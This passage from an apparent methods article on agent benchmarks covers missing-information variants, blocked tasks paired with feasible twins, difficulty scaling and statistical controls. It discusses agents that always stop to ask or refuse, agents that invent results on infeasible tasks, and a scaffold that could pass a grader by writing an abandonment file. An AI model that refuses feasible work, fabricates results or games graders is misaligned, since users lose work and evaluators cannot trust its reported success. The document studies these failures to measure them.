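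If they did, selection may account for part of GPT-5.2's 22-point gain on that benchmark. Suppose the model solves a certain variant in 30% of runs. It has a 34% chance (0.7³) of failing three times in a row, in which case the variant counts as outcome-critical. In three fresh runs, the model would have a 66% chance of solving it at least once, and the improvement would look like a benefit of asking.

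Models can also fail a variant for reasons other than the missing fact. On the full versions of the 40 outcome-critical tasks from TheAgentCompany, the models scored only 45% to 63%, so they might have failed around half of those variants even with nothing removed. The labels are more convincing on MCP-Atlas, where the models solved nearly all the full versions but only 8% to 14% of the outcome-critical variants.

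A benign label is uncertain for a different reason. It may mean only that agents and the benchmark's author make the same default assumption, such as that a meeting lasts 30 minutes. An agent that asks how long the meeting should be has done nothing wrong, because a real user might want an hour. Any of these labels can also become outdated when a new model finds facts that older ones missed.

Blocked tasks can have the same weakness. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a pipeline that makes a task infeasible by hiding the tools that every successful run used. A later agent may still find a route that none of those runs took.

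For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) instead had trained annotators put three to five gaps or contradictions into each of 300 programming and database tasks, and reviewers rejected any that an agent could resolve by searching or guessing. The team checked these decisions by running agents on the tasks. The reference models could pass no more than 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions, and at least one had to come close to 90% when given all the answers. This takes far more work than LHAW's pipeline, but other people can examine the reasons behind the labels.

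Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39.3% when it had to ask for some of it. On the programming tasks, its pass rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions themselves with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall (R) is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. Then

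Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a task has five gaps and the agent resolves four of them with 50 questions, recall is 80% but precision is only 8%, and Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that resolves the same four with five questions scores 80% on all three measures. Recall is undefined for a task with no gaps, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero, so Ask-F1 can't measure how often an agent interrupts a user who has already said everything necessary. Measuring that requires complete tasks alongside the incomplete ones.

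### Blocked tasks and their feasible twins

In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) made blocked versions of feasible tasks and kept each original as a control. They made 96 blocked tasks from the command-line jobs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and another 96 from the retail tasks in τ²-bench.

| Type | What blocks the task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | Something the task needs does not exist | Recover eleven records when only five ever existed |
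| Ambiguous | Requirements conflict or leave the task undecided | Modify an item but keep its order cancellable |
| Trap | The obstacle appears only once work has begun | The order turns out to belong to another customer |

The correct response is to stop and give the reason. In the retail tasks, no answer from the simulated user can remove the obstacle.

A blocked run passes under the strict score if the agent recognises the obstacle, does not invent a result, formally abandons the task and gives the correct reason. The agent must abandon the task itself, because a scaffold can do it automatically. With one such scaffold, described by Chen and colleagues, a grader that checked only for the abandonment file would have passed 53 of 64 blocked tasks, although the agent wrote none of the files. The feasible twins keep their original graders.

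As the agent on 64 blocked Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 but met the strict standard for responding to it in only 26.

Chen and colleagues then tried to improve the scaffold without retraining the model. They ran an eight-round search in which a second agent proposed changes to the prompts and control software, and kept the version with the best score. When the score counted only blocked tasks, strict success rose from 45.3% to 93.8% on Terminal-Bench and from 42.2% to 60.9% on the retail tasks. These results were measured on the same tasks that guided the search.

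On new retail tasks, by contrast, strict success on blocked tasks was 8 of 32 both before and after the search, while the number of feasible twins solved fell from 19 of 32 to 9. Testing only the blocked tasks would have missed this decline. Counting needless refusals would have missed it too, because the agent refused none of the feasible tasks. The decline appeared only in the original graders' results. A separate search that also rewarded finishing feasible tasks produced a scaffold with which the agent succeeded on 10 of the unseen blocked tasks and 19 of the feasible ones. These results come from one run per task, so the difference between 8 and 10 means little.

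Traps remained the hardest type. No scaffold passed any of the 11 unseen retail traps, even when Chen and colleagues stopped requiring a correct reason.

### Scoring 100 pairs

Suppose a tester has 100 feasible tasks, each paired with a blocked version. An agent passes a feasible task if it completes it without stopping, and a blocked task if it stops to ask or report. One agent always proceeds and completes 80 of the feasible tasks. Another always stops to ask. A third tries to tell the two kinds of task apart. It completes 70 feasible tasks, stops on 75 blocked ones, and passes both tasks in 52 pairs.

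| Summary | Always proceeds | Always asks | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible tasks passed | 80% | 0% | 70% |
| Blocked tasks passed | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Average over all 200 tasks | 40% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Average at the same rates, with 180 feasible and 20 blocked tasks | 72% | 10% | 70.5% |
| Pairs with both halves passed | 0% | 0% | 52% |

On the blocked tasks alone, the agent that always asks would have a perfect score. The third agent has the highest plain average in the balanced set, but the agent that always proceeds scores higher when most tasks are feasible. The mix also mattered in the search that rewarded both kinds of task. On Terminal-Bench, that search used 64 blocked tasks and 43 feasible ones, so an agent that handled every blocked task correctly but completed no feasible ones would have scored 60%, compared with 54% for the starting scaffold.

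Only the measure in the last row, which Liu and colleagues call paired accuracy, gives zero to both agents that ignore the task. An agent that stops at random with probability p has a p(1 − p) chance of proceeding and stopping on the correct halves of a pair, so its expected pass rate is at most 25% of pairs.

Each of AgentAbstain's 263 pairs contains a feasible task and one that calls for restraint. On average, the 17 models passed 80.6% of the feasible tasks and 59.1% of the restraint tasks, but they passed both tasks in only 45.7% of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest paired rates, at 59.5% and 59.4%. Gemini passed 90.5% of the feasible tasks and 65.4% of the restraint tasks, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%. A company that worries about unwanted bank transfers would prefer Opus, so the two separate rates should be reported with the paired rate.

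If a simulated user answers questions, as in LHAW, an agent that always asks can still finish the task. It may then pass on both the complete and the incomplete request in every pair. Evaluators would have to count the questions it asks on the complete requests to see that it can't tell when a question is necessary.

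## Grading perturbations by difficulty

Many benchmarks sort their variants into levels such as light, medium and heavy, and report a score for each level. These labels can be ambiguous. A calendar agent may fail a "heavy" variant because the tester changed a lot, or because the task was to rearrange a full week of meetings, which the agent would have failed however it was worded.

Perturbed tasks can be graded on two separate scales. The task difficulty tier describes how hard the seed task is before any change, and perturbation strength describes how large or severe the change is.

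### Crossing tiers with strengths

Gupta gives each of ReliabilityBench's four domains two task tiers. A scheduling task is either a simple booking or one with a conflict to handle, and a travel task is a request for either a direct flight or the cheapest one. A tester who applies the same edits to both tiers gets a grid of success rates by tier and edit. The rates in this example grid are invented.

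| Task tier | Clean request | Light edit: the date in another format | Heavier edit: also an irrelevant remark and a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple booking | 95% | 92% | 85% |
| Booking with a conflict | 70% | 62% | 45% |

Each row shows how the edits affect one kind of task, and each column shows how much harder the second tier is under the same edit. Between light variants of the simple bookings and heavier variants of the conflicts, the score falls from 92% to 45%. Of those 47 points, 30 come from the harder task and 17 from the heavier edit. A tester who had made only those two sets of variants could wrongly attribute the whole drop to the edits.

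The edits also lower scores more on the harder tier, by 25 points compared with 10 on the easier one, and an average over both tiers would hide this difference. Gupta's published results are not split by tier, so they can't be used to fill in a grid like this.

Existing labels do not always separate task difficulty from perturbation strength. Cybench, for example, has easy and hard versions of its security exercises, which Honarvar and colleagues describe as differing in how much the prompt tells the agent. The exercise is the same in both versions, so the labels reflect perturbation strength, although they look like task tiers.

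Testers set strength levels in three main ways. They weight the edits, count them, or run agents and rank the edits by how much they reduce the agents' performance.

### Assigned weights in ReliabilityBench

Gupta gives the strength of a rewording as a number from 0 to 1:

ε = Σ wᵢ · 1[MRᵢ applied]

Each MRᵢ is a type of rewording that should leave the correct end state unchanged, such as substituting a synonym or changing the date format, and wᵢ is its weight. The bracket equals 1 if the tester applied that type and 0 otherwise, so ε is the total weight of the types used in a variant. Gupta defines three levels above the baseline, but the experiment assigns variants to them differently.

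| Level | Edits in the definition | Edits in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 (light) | Synonyms | Synonyms, new date formats, reordered constraints |
| ε = 0.2 (medium) | Also reordered constraints and irrelevant remarks | Also irrelevant remarks, mid-task corrections and paraphrases |
| ε = 0.3 (heavy) | Also paraphrases and corrections | Not run |

Gupta does not publish the individual weights, and no set of positive weights could fit both the definition and the experiment. In the definition, five types of edit add up to 0.3. The experiment's medium level includes the same five types plus new date formats, but its stated total is only 0.2. The "medium" result may therefore be for rewording that counts as heavy under the definition.

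A second number, λ, sets how often tools fail.

| Level | Chance of a fault per tool call | Kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 7.5% | Timeouts, slow responses, empty responses |
| λ = 0.2 | 17.5% | Timeouts, temporary rate limits, partial responses, changed data formats, stale data |
| λ = 0.3 | 27.5% | Timeouts, dropped connections, permanent rate limits, partial responses, changed data formats, cascading failures |

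Faults become more frequent at each level, but their type also changes. A retry can get past a timeout but not a permanent rate limit. If the success rate fell between two of these levels, the tester would not know whether the frequency or the type of fault caused the drop.

At the same fault level, tasks with more tool calls are also more likely to have a fault. If each call has a 17.5% chance of a fault, a task with two calls has a 32% chance of at least one, and a task with five calls has a 62% chance. In ReliabilityBench, scheduling tasks took 2.1 calls on average and travel tasks took 5.4, so a fixed λ disrupts the travel agent more. A tester who wants equal disruption would have to fix the number of faults per task instead.

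### The reliability surface

Gupta combines both scales with pass^k, the chance that all of k runs succeed, in what he calls a reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = E[pass^k(perturb_ε(τ), A) | fault profile λ]

Here τ is a task, A is the agent, and E is the average over tasks. For example, R(2, 0.1, 0.2) is the average chance that the agent completes a lightly reworded task twice in a row while 17.5% of its tool calls go wrong.

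The main experiment used 20 tasks, five from each domain, and two now-outdated models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Each model ran in two scaffolds. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reviews its failures. In each scaffold, each model ran every task twice at every combination of three wording levels (0, 0.1 and 0.2) and two fault levels (0 and 0.2), for 20 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 480 runs per model. A further 320 runs tested kinds of fault separately, bringing the total across both models to 1,280.

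Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% at the medium level. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. With Gemini as the model, ReAct's fell from 97.5% to 90.0% and Reflexion's from 96.3% to 86.3%.

The 96.9% corresponds to 155 of 160 runs, and each wording level has 160 runs only if those with tool faults are counted, so it is not a clean score in the usual sense. A figure caption gives the same number as the pass^2 rate with no rewording and no faults. But that point on the surface has only 40 pairs of runs, so its pass^2 would have to be a multiple of 2.5%, which 96.9% is not. The 84.0% that Gupta gives for rewording and faults together is not a multiple of 2.5% either. The overall fall of 14 successes in 160 runs is therefore easier to trust than any single point on the surface, though its confidence interval is wide because there are only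 20 tasks.

In the separate fault test, agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with only timeouts and 75 of 80 with only rate limits, both at λ = 0.2. The difference is small, but the definition of λ does not ensure that the two fault types are equally hard.

### What the numbers on the scale mean

Testers choose the weights that label the levels, so level 0.2 isn't necessarily twice as strong as level 0.1. A tester could relabel the two levels 0.3 and 0.4 without changing any of the runs. Their order would stay the same, but any result that uses the ratio between them would change.

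Gupta reports two such results. One is the slope of the surface, which measures how fast success falls as a level rises. ReAct's success rate fell 7.5 points as the fault level λ rose from 0 to 0.2, or 3.75 points per 0.1. The published slope is −0.38 per 0.1, which would be a drop of 38 points, about ten times as steep. The published figure therefore seems to be the slope per whole unit of λ.

The other is the volume under the surface:

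V = ∫∫∫ R(k, ε, λ) dk dε dλ

The integral runs from 0 to 1 for both ε and λ, and from 1 to the largest number of runs for k. With two runs, a perfect agent would have a volume of 1. Gupta reports volumes of 0.900 for ReAct and 0.875 for Reflexion. But the experiment covers only the range from 0 to 0.2 on each scale, which is 4% of the area, so the measured part can contribute at most 0.04. Near λ = 1, almost every tool call would fail, and no agent could keep a success rate close to 90%, so the published volumes must summarise the measured points in some other way. A plain average over the points, with the points listed, would be easier to interpret.

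### Counting changes in Evolve-CTF

Honarvar and colleagues, at Imperial College London and the UK AI Security Institute, combined increasing numbers of changes to the code in security exercises without changing what the programs do. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, can rename everything in a program and insert redundant loops, conditionals, functions or comments, or all four. It can also pass the result to a third-party obfuscator, which scrambles names and text and compresses the file.

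The study used 16 exercises, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode. The exercises were chosen from those that leading models could already solve, because changing an exercise that agents already fail reveals little. Each exercise has 24 versions, which combine two renaming options, six insertion options (none, one of four kinds, or all four) and two obfuscation options. The study tested nine models, four of them also in a high-reasoning setting, for 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted every version of every exercise five times, giving 1,040 runs per combination of options and 24,960 in all.

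| Inserted code | No other change | Renamed | Obfuscated | Renamed and obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Comments | 97.0% | 96.1% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| Conditionals | 95.1% | 91.0% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Functions | 94.3% | 89.4% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| Loops | 88.5% | 81.2% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| All four | 64.0% | 55.7% | 24.7% | 24.2% |

Counting changes orders the versions sensibly in the first column, where one insertion leaves success at 88.5% or higher and all four lower it to 64.0%. The method fails for obfuscation, which counts as one change but lowers success far more than renaming and all four insertions together. Further changes to an obfuscated program make little difference, and the 90% confidence intervals of all 12 obfuscated versions overlap.

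In three of the exercises, the agent only has to run a supplied script, and nearly every model solved every version. If models always solve those three, the averages imply roughly the following grid.

| Exercises | Original | All four insertions | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that need only a script run | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The other 13 | 98% | 56% | 12% |

The success rate under obfuscation is 28.4%, and about two-thirds of that comes from exercises that obfuscation cannot make harder. Honarvar and colleagues think there is a good case for leaving such exercises out of evaluations.

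### How a tree isolates each change

The 24 versions form a tree with the original exercise at the root. Each version below it applies one more transformation to its parent, so comparing the two shows the effect of that transformation. Adding loops lowers the score by 9.5 points when the parent is the original program and by 16.1 points when the parent is the renamed program.

| Inserted code | Points lost in the original program | Points lost in the renamed program |
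|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Conditionals | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| Functions | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| Loops | 9.5 | 16.1 |
| All four | 34.0 | 41.6 |

Renaming alone lowered performance by only 0.7 points, and Honarvar and colleagues conclude that models are highly robust to it. In the tree, however, every kind of insertion lowered performance more after renaming. Readable names may help an agent tell the working code from the filler, which it needs to do only when there is filler.

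A tree also keeps the number of versions manageable, since all possible combinations would give hundreds per exercise. But it leaves some large steps. The version with all four insertions comes directly after the original, with no versions that have two or three, so these results don't show whether loops and functions alone would have caused most of the 34-point loss.

### Whether four changes are worse than their sum

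Honarvar and colleagues describe the effect of combining the four insertions as greater than the sum of its parts. Checking this requires predicting the combined effect if the insertions acted independently.

One way is to assume that each insertion removes a fixed share of the successes, whatever else has changed. Loops leave 88.5/98.0 of them, conditionals 95.1/98.0, and so on. The prediction is

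98.0% × (88.5/98.0) × (95.1/98.0) × (94.3/98.0) × (97.0/98.0) = 81.8%

Subtracting the four losses from 98.0% gives nearly the same answer, 80.9%. The measured rate was 64.0%, with a 90% interval from 58.9% to 69.2%, so the combination lowered the rate much more than either calculation predicts.

A third calculation uses odds, the number of successes per failure. The original programs have odds of 49 to 1. Loops divide the odds by about 6.4, conditionals by 2.5, functions by 3.0 and comments by 1.5. Applying all four factors lowers the odds to about 0.68 to 1, a success rate of 40%. By this standard, the combination reduced success less than independent effects would have.

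Multiplying shares suits changes that each block some attempts outright, while odds suit changes that each add to the agent's total work, which it can handle up to a point. The failures look more like the second case. Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failures came when the agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, and only 1.1% came after three wrong answers. Agents also made about twice as many tool calls on the combined version as on the original. An agent may have enough tokens to deal with any one kind of insertion but run out when it meets all four.

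The combined version also contains fewer insertions of each kind, because the tool divides a fixed number among the four kinds to keep the program from growing too long. Fewer insertions of each kind should do less harm. Accounting for this would widen the gap between the measured 64.0% and the 81.8% prediction, but it could bring the odds prediction closer to the measured rate. The combined effect is therefore larger than the sum of the separate effects in percentage points, but this does not establish that the insertions reinforce each other.

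### Ranking changes by measured effect

A tester can run agents on the variants first and sort them by success rate, rather than guess how strong each perturbation is. The Evolve-CTF scores would give three natural levels, with success rates of 81% to 97%, 56% to 64%, and 23% to 29%.

Like LHAW's labels for missing information, levels made this way depend on the agents that produced them. A larger token limit could move the combined insertions into the easiest group. If the same runs set the levels and supply the results, scores must fall from one level to the next. The tester therefore needs separate runs, preferably with other models, to show that the order holds.

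Zheng and colleagues instead set their three strengths by rule and then measured the effect. Average success fell from 97.9% on clean tasks to 86.9%, 72.4% and 49.1% as strength increased, but it did not fall at every step for every type of change. An explicit, heavy tool failure can be easier to recognise than a lighter mixture of outdated and partial results. They therefore treat strength as a setting the tester controls and do not assume that raising it always lowers the score.

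Strength levels are also not comparable between types of perturbation. Averaged over the three strengths, agents succeeded on 93.0% of variants with changed tool names and on 14.2% of those with evidence removed from tool outputs. Agents must therefore have passed at least 79% of the heavy name changes, even if they passed every light and medium one. They can have passed at most 43% of the variants with light evidence removal, even if they failed every medium and heavy one. Heavy name changes were thus easier than light evidence removal, so reporting only that a perturbation was "heavy" omits its type, which is more informative than its strength.

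A sharp drop in accuracy at the top of a difficulty scale may mean that the top level tests a different kind of task. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) graded changes to questions from L0 to L5 and tested four models without tools. Accuracy held up fairly well through L4, then dropped sharply at L5, where OpenAI's o4-mini scored 65%, compared with 98% at L0. But L5 introduces questions with impossible premises, which a model should answer by pointing out the problem. A model that handles increasingly messy wording may still fail these questions, so they belong on a separate scale.

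Some perturbations may not differ in difficulty. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that different perturbations of ordinary language tasks, such as replacing spaces with tabs, had largely equivalent effects and acted like random noise. Those perturbations kept the meaning and involved no agents, so the result does not conflict with the large differences above. It does suggest that testers should check whether formatting changes differ in difficulty before dividing them into levels.

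### A small edit can do more damage than a large one

Xu and colleagues found no sign that the size of an edit, an obvious measure of its strength, predicts the damage it does. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, they sorted 67 edits to tool descriptions and tool lists into four levels, from a change in one field to the removal of a whole tool.

| Level | Edit | Variants | Drop in success | Net tasks lost |
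|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Rewrite a tool's description | 19 | 21.1 points | 4 |
| L2 | Change the list of allowed actions | 6 | 16.7 points | 1 |
| L3 | Add a tool that does not exist | 23 | 4.3 points | 1 |
| L4 | Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 points | 1 |

At L1, for instance, the description of a file-reading tool falsely says it can open only certain file types. At L4, the tool is missing from the list. Xu and colleagues suggest that the false description does more harm because the tool still runs without an error, so the agent gets no sign that it was misled. An agent that finds a tool missing can look for another way to open the file. Successful runs also used about 98,000 more tokens on average after a rewritten description, compared with about 12,000 more after a removal.

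The explanation is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. The last column, calculated from the drops and group sizes, shows that the gap between L1 and L4 is three tasks. The groups also contain different tasks, and the examples for each level differ in type of defect as well as size, with false information at L1 and missing information at L4. Xu and colleagues call the comparison descriptive for these reasons. A stronger test would make all four edits to the same tool in the same task and run each several times.

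### Making an easy task harder in steps

Keren and colleagues generate customer-service tasks with a method called TASTE. They begin with a deliberately clear base task, check that it works, and only then make it harder.

In one base task, an airline customer gives his user ID and both reservation numbers, states which flights he wants and waits for the agent to finish each step. The harder version has the same correct sequence of tool calls, but the customer tells the agent to find the reservations itself, insists on using a credit card that isn't in his profile, claims a higher membership level than he has and demands $150 in compensation instead of $50.

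Three calls to a language model produce the harder version:

1. The model looks at each step that changes data and picks ways to complicate it from a catalogue. The user might give plausible but wrong details, demand something the policy forbids or hold back information.
2. It adds decoys to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.
3. It rewrites the user's instructions to make use of these complications.

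The new version goes through validation again, including an attempt by an agent with partial hints. If it keeps failing, the system tries a "lite" version with milder complications and no decoys. If that fails too, the base task stays in the benchmark.

This fallback keeps every task in the set, but the set then mixes perturbations of three strengths, so a tester should record which strength each task ended up with. The hardest versions are probably the most likely to be replaced, because the hinted agent sometimes fails valid tasks.

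Keren and colleagues tested two agents on harder versions of airline and retail tasks. Success was 36% to 55% lower than on the base tasks when Gemini 3 wrote the harder versions, and 16% to 37% lower when GPT-5.2 wrote them. The same instructions produced different amounts of added difficulty depending on the model that followed them, so the definition of a difficulty level should include the model as well as the instructions.

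They also adapted the method to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate everyday apps. On 50 tasks, with one run each, four models scored 84–86% on the base versions and 50–60% on the hardened ones. The two models used as targets during the hardening had relative drops of 35% and 41%. The other two dropped by 29% and 36%, so the order of difficulty also held for models that were not used to set it.

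These comparisons are better evidence about strength than the headline result, in which Gemini 3 Flash scored 72% on the existing airline tasks and 34% on the new ones with the same simulated user. Correct solutions average 11.4 tool calls for the new tasks and 2.8 for the old ones, so the new tasks are in a higher tier as well as having added complications.

Tiers and strengths may also be confounded within the new benchmark. Agents scored 13 to 20 points lower on long tasks than on short ones, and 16 to 31 points lower on tasks where a large share of the steps change data. Keren and colleagues treat both features as ways to control difficulty. But hardening a task involves looking for a complication at every step that changes data, so tasks with many such steps may also have received more complications. Scores for the base versions, split by tier, would separate the effect of the tier from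 that of the added complications.

### What a defensible level needs

Each difficulty level needs a rule that another tester could follow to produce variants of the same strength. For the calendar task, level 1 might change the date format, level 2 might also add an irrelevant remark, and level 3 might also have the user correct the time. Each level includes the edits from the level below, which makes it easier to tell which edit caused a further drop in score.

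Every level also needs its own validity check because strong edits are more likely to break a task, as Zheng and colleagues' heaviest deletions of evidence often did. If a tester checks mostly light variants, the heavy level can contain many impossible tasks that are mistaken for difficult ones.

The order of difficulty has to be measured, even when the design gives good reason to expect it. For instance, removing the notice from Bai and colleagues' double-click websites was very unlikely to help an agent, and the average score was lower without it. The effect of adding edits is harder to predict. If the user in the calendar task says "Sorry, I meant 09:00", the correction gives the time in the calendar's own notation, which may make level 3 easier than level 2.

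To check that higher levels are harder, the tester can run every level of the same seed tasks on a few agents that will not appear in the final comparison. If level 3 is no harder than level 2, the tester can merge the two or label the results by type of edit without ranking them.

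## Choosing tasks, repeats and comparisons

A calendar agent passes 80% of its tasks in clean runs and 71% after a tester rewords the requests. The rewording may have caused the drop, but chance, an update to the scaffold or the way the tester picked the tasks could also explain it. Most of these other explanations are much easier to rule out when planning a sweep than afterwards.

### How much results vary when nothing changes

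Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task, whether or not the task is perturbed. If the tester runs every task once clean and once perturbed, the chance that the agent solves the clean version and fails the perturbed one is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. In 300 such pairs, the perturbation would appear to cause about 48 failures even though it has no effect.

A failure followed by a success is just as likely, so the average drop would still be close to zero. The 48 pairs are misleading only if you look at the losses without the gains. This problem affects audits like the one by Xu and colleagues, who read 30 runs in which an agent failed a variant after passing the clean task. The agent had attempted each clean task only once, so it might also have failed some of them on a second clean run.

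Real agents are usually more consistent than the one in this example, because they solve some tasks nearly always and others almost never. In the ShellBench results of Koc and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts, and 26.3% of its sets of three identical attempts mixed successes and failures. Two runs drawn at random from a mixed set have a one-in-three chance of being a success followed by a failure, whether the set has one success or two. About 8.8% of all identical pairs (26.3 / 3) would therefore look like losses, and about 14% of single successes (8.8 / 62.5) would not repeat.

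The same model was much more consistent on desktop tasks. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), Astra attempted 50 OSWorld tasks five times each and solved 42 in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. The last two columns of the table follow from these results.

| Agent and tasks | Single runs passed | Identical pairs with success, then failure | Expected in 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented agent, 80% on every task | 80% | 16% | 48 |
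| Average of 59 model and scaffold pairings, ShellBench | 44.4% | 11.0% | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ShellBench | 62.5% | 8.8% | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50 OSWorld tasks | 87.2% | 0.8% | 2 |

A tester therefore can't reuse a noise estimate from another benchmark, even for the same model. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports the most variation on complex tasks that span several applications, where an early difference between runs has more steps to grow. On one expense-claim task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

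Agents' scores vary between identical runs even when the model's randomness is turned down. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three coding models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. They ran each model in each scaffold ten times at the usual temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and ten times at zero, where a model should always pick the most likely word. Across the twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature zero, one model still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%, because the software that serves models does its arithmetic slightly differently from run to run.

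### Matched pairs and repeated clean runs

In a matched design, the tester compares each variant with its own seed task and then averages the differences. This keeps the large differences in difficulty between tasks out of the result. If the tester compared 50 clean tasks with variants of 50 other tasks, those differences could hide the drop. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Wang that paired analysis can be several times more powerful when two models answer the same questions. The same reasoning applies to two versions of a task.

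The clean half of each pair needs particular care if several variants share it. Xu and colleagues compared one clean run of each task with 12 variants. If the agent passed the clean task by luck, all 12 comparisons are likely to look like losses. The noise that the runs add to the average drop is then proportional to

√(1/c + 1/12)

where c is the number of clean runs per task, assuming clean and perturbed runs are equally noisy. With one clean run, almost all of this noise comes from the clean side. Three more clean runs per task would have meant 75 extra runs on top of each model's 325 per benchmark, and would have cut this noise by about 45%.

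The best number of clean runs depends on what the tester wants to measure. To estimate the average drop over k variants, each run once, a tester should spend about half of all runs on clean tasks. To compare each variant with the clean task separately, it is most efficient to do about √k clean runs for each run of a variant, or three to four for 12 variants.

### Keeping everything else the same

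A matched pair isolates the effect of the perturbation only if the model, scaffold, settings and limits are the same for both tasks. Changing these can affect scores more than many perturbations do. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an analysis by Epoch AI in which changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 63.0% of attempts in OpenClaw and 53.2% in Claude Code, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 19.1 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest.

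An open model's score can also depend on which company serves it. Epoch AI found that GLM-4.6 answered around 80% of a set of science questions correctly through some providers and under 40% through others. Koc and colleagues therefore fixed the provider for the DeepSeek models, and left out one combination of model and scaffold because the scaffold could not fix the provider without modification. Providers also update their systems, so alternating clean and perturbed runs is safer than finishing all the clean runs first.

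Both sides of a comparison need the same limits on tokens, steps and time, but a limit that is barely enough for the seed task will cause failures on any perturbation that adds a few steps. Honarvar and colleagues set their limit at 200,000 tokens because that was far more than the original exercises needed, yet nearly all failures still came from reaching it. A tester who sets a generous limit and records the tokens each run uses can later work out how many runs would have passed under a smaller limit, provided the agent doesn't adjust its work to the limit.

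Xu and colleagues left runs that ended without a score out of their averages. This is reasonable when a server fails at random, but if a perturbation makes an agent repeat the same steps until the run breaks off, excluding that run understates the harm. Counting unscored runs separately for clean tasks and variants would reveal this.

### Controls for the edit itself

Many perturbations add text, which may lower an agent's success regardless of its content. A control variant that adds irrelevant text of the same length in the same place measures this effect. For the calendar agent, one variant might add the false statement "The booking tool accepts only times written in words." Its control could add "The office kitchen has only cups made of glass." If the false statement lowers success by 12 points and the control lowers it by 9, only 3 points are due to the falsehood.

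In Honarvar and colleagues' study, inserted comments work somewhat like such a control because they also add text to the program. Comments lowered success by only 1 point, while inserted loops lowered it by 9.5 points. Longer files alone are therefore unlikely to explain the effect of the loops, although a nested loop is probably longer than a comment.

Without its control, an experiment on repairing agents might have suggested that a detector was useful. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested a detector that warns an agent when a tool's result looks wrong. The control attached the same warning, in the same words, to the next result that looked fine. Two models each attempted 57 workflows. Compared with no warning, well-timed warnings raised completion by 7.0 and 5.3 points, and mistimed warnings raised it by 8.8 and 1.8 points. The difference between the two kinds of warning was only 0.88 points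 (95% interval −4.39 to 6.14), so there is no good evidence that the timing helped.

Two more controls test the sweep as a whole. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an earlier study by Kaplan that compared two samples from the same model and included one condition known to have no effect and others known to have an effect. In an agent sweep, the tester can run unchanged copies of the seed tasks through the whole process as if they were variants. A clear drop in scores on these copies points to a fault in the software. The tester can also include a change that must cause failure, such as removing the only booking tool, to check that the grader records the failure.

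### An interval for ReliabilityBench

The wording results of Gupta show how to judge whether a drop is larger than chance would produce. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs with the original requests and 141 of 160 with the most heavily reworded ones, a difference of 8.75 points. If all 320 runs were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.969 × 0.031 / 160 + 0.881 × 0.119 / 160) = 0.029

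The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.7 points, to each side, so it would run from about 3 to 14 points and exclude zero.

But the runs are not independent, because each set of 160 consists of eight runs on each of 20 tasks. If one rewording is confusing, all eight runs may fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one run. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small.

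The remedy is to resample whole tasks, a method called a cluster bootstrap:

1. For each of the 20 tasks, calculate the clean success rate minus the perturbed one.
2. Draw 20 tasks at random, putting each back after it is drawn. Some will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
3. Average the differences of the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat the last two steps 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

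Each time the bootstrap draws a task, it includes all of that task's runs and variants. The result depends on how the 14 lost successes are spread over the tasks, which Gupta does not report. If 14 tasks each lost one success, the interval would run from about 6 to 11 points, which is narrower than the simple calculation suggests. If one task lost all eight of its successes and another lost six, the interval would run from 0 to about 22 points. The lower end would be 0 because around 12% of the resamples would include neither task. Rewording usually affects some tasks more than others, so the true interval is probably wider than 5.7 points each way. With only 20 tasks, the bootstrap is also rough and tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

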